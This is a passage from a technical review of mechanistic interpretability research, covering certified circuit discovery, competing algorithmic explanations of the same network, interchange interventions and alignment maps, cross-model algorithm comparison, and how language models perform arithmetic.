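Leaving out the unstable edges usually made the circuits much smaller without reducing accuracy. On image models, where the team could compare the two, certification did better than a simple majority vote over the same number of runs, so requiring strong agreement helped beyond the effect of averaging. In a test on an image model, storing and reusing each example's scores kept the total time for certification to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

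On IOI-Hard with distracting text, the improvement to 91% accuracy puts the circuit above the full model's 79%, so the circuit gets queries right that the model gets wrong. Such a circuit may be useful, but it describes the model less closely. For each row, Anani and colleagues also tried nine combinations of p_del and τ and reported the one with the highest accuracy, which probably makes the certified circuits look a little better than they are.

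The largest guarantees need caution. With 100 queries and p_del = 0.99, a run keeps one query on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. If those empty runs selected no edges, no edge could get more than about 63% of the votes, and the lowest threshold is 85%. The implementation must therefore handle empty runs in some other way, and redrawing them would break the independence that the formula assumes. The guarantees of 8 and 9 edits for IOI don't have this problem, because those runs keep about five queries. But they are small compared with the roughly 37 edits by which a typical bootstrap dataset of 100 queries differs from the original.

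Abstaining could also remove a step the circuit needs if the model is redundant. If two edges do the same job and each gets half the votes, the procedure abstains on both. This would resemble what happened in Pythia-1.4B when only edges common to all conditions remained. The GPT-2 circuits kept their accuracy, perhaps because they are still large, with about 4,200 edges, or 12.9% of the model's total.

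The certificate covers only which edges the discovery method selects when the dataset changes. It assumes the method and its settings stay the same, although Méloux and colleagues found that changing these could replace most of a circuit. Unlike certificates for a fixed circuit over a region of inputs, it does not guarantee how the circuit behaves on a new query. If a discovery method ignored its data and always returned the same hundred edges, those edges would win every vote and receive the best certificate the settings allow, even if they reproduced none of the model's behaviour. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test, as does any claim about the algorithm the selected edges carry out.

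## Whether a circuit determines one algorithm

A circuit is a set of parts and connections. A discovery method that returned the same set every time would still not show what the parts compute. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which heads mattered for IOI, but they needed further experiments to conclude that some of those heads copy names. An algorithmic specification records conclusions like this one, so it matters whether the same evidence could also support a different conclusion.

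Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two ways of getting from a network to an algorithm. The where-then-what route finds a circuit and then labels its parts, as the IOI study did. The what-then-where route starts with a proposed algorithm and searches the network for places that could hold its variables. Labelling takes a lot of manual work. Searching for variables is easier to automate, but it can only confirm algorithms that somebody has thought of. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that for complex tasks it is often unclear which algorithm to propose.

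### Swapping a variable

The what-then-where route relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The basic test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that compares the network's new output with the one the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. The researcher could test this as follows.

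1. Run the network on a base query, 2 + 3 + 4. The answer is 9, and s should be 5.
2. Run it on a source query, 6 + 1 + 7. The answer is 14, and s should be 7.
3. Work out what the algorithm would give for the base query if s were 7 instead of 5. The answer is 7 + 4 = 11.
4. Run the network on the base query again, but at the place that supposedly holds s, substitute the values from the source run. See whether the answer is 11.

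Neither query has 11 as its normal answer, and other hypotheses about the same place predict other numbers.

| What the tested place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| a alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The complete sum | 14 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

One success could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of queries. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A pair can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different answers for it. If the source query were 2 + 1 + 7, with the same first number as the base, swapping a + b and swapping b alone would both give 7.

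*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the formal definition of a constructive causal abstraction, which requires an alignment between the network and the algorithm. An alignment divides the network's internal variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything left over. It also gives each of the algorithm's variables a function that translates the values in its block into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a constructive causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

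Blocks of neurons are often too rigid, because a network may spread a quantity like s over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, therefore uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses an internal vector h in new coordinates. The intervention becomes

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the coordinates assigned to s taken from φ(h_source)).

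Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions, and the IIA is then measured on separate queries. DAS normally allows only rotations as maps. This limit matters because training optimizes the map to make the proposed algorithm fit.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these methods lead to a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the team to try every circuit.

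For the where-then-what route, they ran each possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then searched each of these circuits for every way to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' actual values. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

The same set of neuron values can support several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if every value above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The number of possible labelings multiplies across neurons, although the labels chosen for one layer rule out some of the options in the next.

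For the what-then-where route, the team proposed just two algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score for one did not rule out the other.

Many of the 45,543 explanations probably repeat the same algorithm in different neurons, since Méloux and colleagues found only 56 formulas for XOR using AND, OR and negation up to the depth this network allows. They treat such explanations as incompatible, but the difference in location would matter only for a structural specification, not for an algorithmic one. However, the search also missed some explanations because it ignored gates spread over several neurons.

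The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the where-then-what route and from 8 to 3,700 on the other. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might allow fewer alternative explanations, but they also have far more parts.

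Nobody can enumerate all the explanations of a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. The team did test a larger image network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the Pythia models had different edges but were largely interchangeable.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies of the same algorithmic task that gave apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. The field had no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

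### When the alignment map does the work

The XOR results used simple ways of reading variables from neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test on every network that solves the task. The assumptions are:

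- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer produces a different internal vector for each input, so no information about the input is lost;
- at every layer, some internal vector leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

The addition example shows why such a test is uninformative. If the network computes b + c first, its internal vector still identifies all three numbers, so an unrestricted map can compute a + b from it. When the researcher swaps in the source's value of 7, the map can output a vector that the rest of the network turns into 11. The network then passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't use, because the map computes a + b.

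The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Finding one by training could be much harder, so the team also trained non-linear maps and tested them on new queries. For IOI, they used an algorithm that records in a single intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes a network that solves the task.

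Rotations gave more sensible results than non-linear maps. In Pythia-410M, their IIA rose as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps.

A flexible map can easily fit an algorithm with a single yes-or-no variable and two possible names. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that compares pairs of vectors. For one proposed algorithm, which had to store a complete copy of the first vector, even the non-linear maps stayed at an IIA of about 50%. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Practical maps can't fit every algorithm, but an IIA of 100% from a powerful map is still poor evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

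The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, which amounts to assuming that networks store each variable along straight directions in their internal space (the linear representation hypothesis). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly store variables non-linearly, and a search limited to linear maps would miss such variables. Researchers never settled the same dispute about how complex to make probes, the small classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors.

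### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can produce false matches too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that no competent model of English follows, which is to use "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. A model's internal vectors may have two unconnected directions, one that separates "man" from "woman" and one that controls the choice between "is" and "are". An alignment map can connect them by defining a new coordinate that lies between the two. Swapping this coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then makes the difference in gender push the model towards a different verb. The team found such a map for Pythia-1B, and the swaps strongly affected the verb.

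They call the result a parasite feature. This particular rule is implausible, but a parasite feature can also imitate a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural proposal is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations alone could not align this variable, but the swaps worked well at layer 20 when the team also allowed a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates. The swaps alone don't establish that the model uses the carry algorithm, because removing those two coordinates hardly affected its addition. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% and a spread of 0.13 points when two random dimensions were removed. The coordinates may contribute a little, or other parts may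 compensate for their loss, but the model evidently doesn't depend on them for carrying. The same kind of linear transformation could also link the carry signal to changes other than ten, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

Llama may still have a carry variable. This result shows only that the successful swaps had not found one. Restricting the maps to rotations would have avoided the mistake. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasites under stricter conditions, so further tests are needed even when the maps are restricted. Their experiments suggest two easy ones. After a successful swap, a researcher can remove the coordinates and check that performance on the task drops. They can also try to align a nonsensical algorithm using the same kind of map. If that works as well, the first success is only weak evidence for the original algorithm.

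### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

Sun and Toneva avoid some of these problems by asking only whether two models use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. An answer would be useful for reuse because, if a large model worked like a small one on some task, researchers could analyse the small model and apply the description to both.

The Congruity procedure is based on the idea that one algorithm can have many implementations, meaning networks that carry it out. Two algorithms count as equivalent if they have the same set of implementations. This definition compares whole sets, so it doesn't require circuits and algorithms to match one to one. Nobody can list those sets, so Congruity estimates whether they are the same.

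1. Find components of each model that don't matter for the task. Changing them yields new networks that should still use the same algorithm. Draw two such implementations of each model, h₁ and h₁* for the first and h₂ and h₂* for the second.
2. Run them on the same inputs and record their internal vectors.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the vectors of one network into those of another, in both directions. A poor fit means a large distance.
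4. Score 1 if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂, and 0 otherwise. Do the same for h₂, comparing its distance to h₂* with its distance to h₁.
5. Repeat this n times, add up all the scores to get s, and compute

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models share an algorithm, an implementation from the same model should be closer than one from the other model in only about half the comparisons. Each comparison where it is closer scores 1, so with two comparisons per round, s/n is about 1 and Congruity is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, the implementation from the same model should always be closer, so s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0. For example, if 26 of the 40 comparisons in 20 rounds score 1, s/n is 1.3 and Congruity is 0.7.

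Adding the two scores together can hide a difference between them. Suppose the first model's implementations are all nearly identical, while the second model's vary a lot. The first comparison might always score 1 and the second always 0. Congruity would then be a perfect 1, even though the first model is easy to tell from the second. Checking the two scores separately would be sensible.

### Six known algorithms, and IOI

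To test Congruity where the right answer is known, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check, for instance, whether neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count appears twice.

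They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. They then trained 100 variants of each compiled model, using a method that preserves the algorithm's causal structure. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer and internal vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from a model's answers which algorithm it used.

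Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low between the others. It was also higher when the algorithms were related, averaging 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The models varied enough in size and shape that a shared architecture alone can't explain the results. But these models were deliberately trained to preserve the intended structure, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

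For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues had found a different circuit that was consistent across Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten implementations of each model by patching attention heads outside its circuit with values from a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared the models' internal vectors on 200 sentences.

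Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, and Sun and Toneva conclude that, for IOI, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. Two pairs between the families had unexpectedly high scores, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and the reason is unknown.

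Models in the same family also share other things, such as their training text and the way they split text into tokens. This could make their internal vectors similar even if their algorithms differed. The IOI test can't rule this out because, according to the earlier studies, the models it compares share a circuit exactly when they belong to the same family. A better test would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

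### What the comparison assumes

Congruity relies on similar internal vectors being a sign of similar algorithms. Sun and Toneva show how far this holds by bounding the distance D between two algorithms' sets of implementations:

(d − δ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ + Δ.

Here d is the distance between the two models' internal vectors, Δ is the largest difference between their outputs on the task, and δ measures how far the internal vectors are from having a simple linear relation to the outputs. L and ω come from the main assumptions. These assume that a small change in a circuit changes the internal vectors only by a limited amount, and L is that limit. They also assume that a fixed set of observable components is enough to tell implementations apart, and that what these components show can be recovered from the internal vectors with an error of at most ω.

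Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. If the internal vectors are very different, so that d is large, the left side of the inequality shows that the algorithms differ. If the vectors are similar, which is the case that matters most for reuse, the right side shows that the algorithms are close only if κ₁ and κ₂ are also small. Short descriptions, such as "output the name that occurs only once", are the most convenient for a specification, but they leave many details open, so their implementations may be far apart. Similar vectors are therefore weaker evidence that the algorithms are close when the descriptions are short.

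The comparison also needs a fixed level of detail. At the coarsest level, every algorithm reads the input and gives the answer. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level were allowed, two models with the same answers would always count as equivalent. For the three-number sum, "adds the numbers" describes both a model that computes a + b first and one that computes b + c first, while "stores a + b, then adds c" describes only the former. In Congruity, the researcher sets the level of detail indirectly by choosing which components to change.

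Congruity does not produce a description of the algorithm. To write a specification, someone must still describe the algorithm in at least one model in the group and test that description. A high congruity score might then justify trying the same description on the other models, which would save work even if each model needed its own check.

### Which kind of answer a specification needs

One response to all this is to add criteria until only one explanation remains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose several from the philosophy of science and consider three especially useful for choosing between rivals. Simplicity is the most familiar, but counting an explanation's parts and measuring its length can lead to different rankings. Fruitfulness is success on data that nobody used to develop the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

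log(accuracy) − complexity.

This criterion guards against patching a description with exceptions. For example, someone could add a clause to the IOI rule to cover sentences that repeat both names, but the clause belongs in the description only if it explains enough extra behaviour to justify its length.

Such criteria can rule out weak explanations but still leave more than one. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node. They suggest that a stricter use of causal abstraction, which would have to account for the parts an explanation leaves out, might help. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations with different basic concepts and identical predictions, so uniqueness may be too much to expect.

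A second, practical response is that if an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it, it may not matter whether other explanations also fit. The carry feature in Llama shows the risk of relying on control. Researchers used it to change the answer to a sum as they intended, but it would be a bad guide to when the model makes carrying mistakes, because the model barely uses it. Prediction is more relevant to a specification, but correct predictions on sampled queries aren't enough.

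The third response, accepting a class of equivalent explanations, suits most specifications best. If two algorithms give the same answer for every input that meets the input condition, either can serve as the description, provided that someone proves it matches the model's answers on all of those inputs. It doesn't matter which of 85 circuits a researcher started from. A structural specification also requires someone to show that the parts it names do what it states, though it doesn't have to claim that no other set of parts would work. This response is harder to apply if a model combines several procedures, because there may be no single algorithm in the class that covers all the queries.

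The equivalence has to hold over the right set of inputs. Suppose the three-number network gives a wrong answer whenever its intermediate sum reaches 100. On small numbers, it is equally accurate to say that the network computes a + b first or that it computes b + c first. But if it computes a + b first, it fails on 60 + 50 + 3 and succeeds on 3 + 50 + 60, and if it computes b + c first, the reverse is true. A specification would need the input condition a + b < 100 in the first case and b + c < 100 in the second. Testing the answers to small sums could not show which condition is right, but the interchange intervention could, because it distinguishes the two algorithms even on 2 + 3 + 4.

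## Several procedures at work on the same query

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a large model has one algorithm per task, because people know several short algorithms for addition and can easily check every answer. If a model mixes procedures even in arithmetic, a specification that describes only one will be wrong about some queries.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper uses attribution graphs, which trace one query through the features of a replacement network. The graph for the query "calc: 36+59=" contains two main paths.

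One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Both paths are needed to get 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by 3 without changing the answer, but an estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85 than to 95, and the model could have answered 85.

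The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table. Anthropic's researchers explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its weighted sums for 1+4 and 2+3 would have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs have 1 and 2 in the first position and 3 and 4 in the second. If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, where the answer isn't 5.

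Interventions on the model support the division into two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although using the last digit of 6+6 would give 92, so the two paths don't explain every detail.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, but not the procedure the model had described. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. Asking a model for its algorithm is therefore an unreliable way to obtain a specification.

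The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables, a spreadsheet of costs, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, none of which look like sums. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year, 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that one step of an algorithm can serve very different queries. How a citation triggers addition in the model is still unknown, and a specification would need that for its input condition.

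These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the queries they tried, and that even those graphs show only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

### Many small rules

Earlier work on open models had found a mechanism that looked less like an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. On queries such as "226 − 68 =", they patched each component with its values from another, randomly chosen calculation. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model computed the answer. This circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96.

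Inside those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of them responded to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make 158 the answer. The team could sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into such types, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

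Ablating all the neurons of one type at a time lowered accuracy on queries that fitted that type's rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The drop was usually smaller on queries that didn't fit the rule. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them.

Wrong answers had more applicable neurons than right ones, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct logit. The team had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied. To predict the errors, a specification would have to include how strongly each neuron responds as well as the rules.

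People compiled the list of rule types by looking for patterns they could recognise. All four models also treat numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors for successive numbers had strong repeating components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The two researchers added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens, and a component that grows steadily with the number. Their model of the vector for a number a is

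helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. A line combined with a circle gives a helix, and here four circles share one line, which makes nine coordinates in all.

They tested this by activation patching, replacing the real vector with the fitted one. Restoring the real vector for one of the numbers raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

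On a circle, adding numbers amounts to adding angles. For 36 + 59, the four circles give the following results.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, after full turns | Property of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 or close to it |

The last circle is enough in principle to identify 95, but 94 and 95 are hard to separate on it because they are less than 4° apart, and the cosine that compares a candidate with the total barely changes over such a small angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in small networks, a slow circle gives neighbouring answers nearly equal scores, and faster circles separate them. The slow and fast circles resemble the two paths in Claude, one for size and one for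 the last digit.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When all but about 1% of the neurons were set to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the queries. Modeling the inputs of the remaining neurons as waves along the helices preserved roughly 75% of their performance.

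Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but their evidence covers only the step's inputs and outputs. They allow that rotation may be one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

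### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements (2025)* divides earlier research on arithmetic into algorithmic and heuristic accounts, and puts these two studies on opposite sides. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Both studies find that attention heads collect the numbers and MLP blocks compute the answer, and two of the models they examine are the same. A neuron that is active when the answer leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 counts as a heuristic in one study and as part of a wave with period 5 in the other.

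The accounts differ about some neurons. A single wave repeats, so it can't describe a neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180, or a feature for numbers that begin with particular digits. The accounts also differ in scope. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were not important for any of the others, so a specification for addition would probably describe little of how the model multiplies.

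The errors matter most for a specification. Exact rotation would give the right answer to all 10,000 sums, but GPT-J gets only 80.5% of them right. The short description explains how the model can add, but it leaves out the details that the errors depend on.

Researchers had earlier studied the rotation account in much smaller networks, one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two procedures for this task. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of two points on a circle. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. It has trouble with opposite points because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and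 8, although their sums differ.

The networks dealt with this by running several imperfect copies in parallel. A Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on details such as its width and the strength of its attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about its remainders. Even if they are the same at that level, the difference between Clock and Pizza would still matter for predicting which pairs a network gets wrong.

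### Tests made since

Later studies of larger models have mostly tried to connect the two views. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that many heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits for individual digits. For example, one neuron is active for results from 900 to 999, a seemingly arbitrary range that matches a hundreds digit of 9. The paper calls these findings preliminary.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that, in three-digit addition, nearly all the computation from about layer 16 onward happens at the last token. The direction that represents a digit changes with the context, roughly by a rotation. An edit that worked in one context failed in another until the researchers rotated it to match. The model may therefore use the same step for two queries but in different coordinates, which a direct comparison of its internal vectors would not show.

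The strongest case for a general procedure comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on hours, days and months. Asked for the time five hours after 22:00, Llama appears to add in base 10, giving 27, and then convert the result to 3, rather than going round a 24-hour circle directly. The paper isolated 28 neurons that write the repeating components for such sums. It covers one model and three kinds of cycle, and all the questions call for addition.

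*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared circuits for calculations written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The circuits overlapped most when the comparison included only a fairly small set of top-ranked neurons, and the overlap declined as lower-ranked neurons were added. If the shared neurons were generic ones that every task needs, the overlap should have kept growing. The pattern was the same for all four operators, which suggests a small shared core plus neurons specific to each format.

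*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit justifies some trust in the model's answers to sums nobody has tested, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. Both conditions can fail when the wording of the question changes.

### When the numbers are spelled out

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To trace each circuit, they compared a query such as "44 + 22 =" with "44 − 22 =" and estimated which MLP neurons made the model prefer its answer to the one over its answer to the other. Using the model's own answers shows how it actually responds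 in formats where it is usually wrong. The top 1% of neurons formed the circuit for each format.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | 1 |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. But most neurons in each circuit still differ from those for digits. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The Italian correlation, 0.47, was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

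The team also measured how strongly the neurons of the digit circuit contributed to the answer on each query. Accuracy was close to zero when they contributed little and higher when they contributed a lot, though even then a correct answer wasn't guaranteed. Activation patching confirmed that the circuit's causal role predicted success, so the result doesn't depend on the approximation used for tracing.

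This could help decide which queries a specification covers, since a low score would be a reason to exclude a query. A high score would not be enough to include one. The model's uncertainty over its next token can be a better warning of wrong answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the score did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), but much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The score did add information that the uncertainty lacked. De Varda and colleagues stress that overlap shows which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute, which formal guarantees would require knowing.

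### When other components take over

Ablating an important component can make it look unimportant, because other components may take over its function, as the backup heads do for the name movers in IOI.

Suppose one head contributes 3 points of a logit difference of 4, and a backup contributes 2.5 points only when that head is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the difference by only 0.5 points, a sixth of its normal contribution.

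Some of this compensation may come from sources other than a dedicated backup. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative name movers may have less to counteract and so subtract less. Layer normalisation can also compensate. It divides the final vector by its size, so removing a large contribution can increase the effect of the others.

Backup behaviour differs from the redundancy among arithmetic heuristics. When some neurons in a bag of heuristics are ablated, the others keep supporting the right answer as they did before, whereas a backup component changes its output in response to the ablation. Accuracy may drop only slightly in both cases, so a researcher has to compare the other components' outputs before and after the ablation to tell the two apart.

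One precaution is to combine ablation with patching. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this for Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, using sequences that contained more of one symbol or more of another. They scored sets of attention heads by how much of the effect of the counts disappeared when they ablated the heads, and by how closely patching in average outputs from the opposite condition reproduced the effect. Backups can lower the ablation score without lowering the patching score. For one ordering of the symbols, the 12 selected heads scored 0.66 on ablation and 0.76 on patching. A high patching score doesn't show that the heads would work alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

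A structural specification should therefore not omit a component just because the model works without it. It must also state whether it describes the intact model or a damaged one. A description of the tested queries can omit a backup that is idle on all of them, but that backup might become active on other queries if the main heads respond weakly there.

### How much a short description can capture

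Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models can be reduced to mechanisms people can understand. Their best argument is that a model's weights contain so much information that any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out nearly all of it. They favour studying patterns spread across many neurons, without first explaining each part. Arithmetic partly supports their view, since even two-digit addition involves thousands of neurons, and short descriptions of how a model adds don't account for many of its errors.

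A specification has to be right about one set of queries, not the whole model, and it can ignore any detail that never changes an answer in that set. The helix also shows that nine coordinates can describe thousands of neurons. But researchers knew what addition was before they looked for it in a model, and there may be no short rule to look for in tasks like judging an essay or diagnosing a patient.

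By contrast, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering towards problems on which it could measure whether a method helped. Partial understanding can be enough to notice a fault or choose between two fixes, and testing it on a concrete task guards against accepting an explanation only because it is appealing. The work on number formats fits this view because it predicts failures without identifying an algorithm. However, a prediction that is usually right only supports a claim about rates. Partial understanding alone can't establish a claim about every query in a set unless the unexplained part provably makes no difference.

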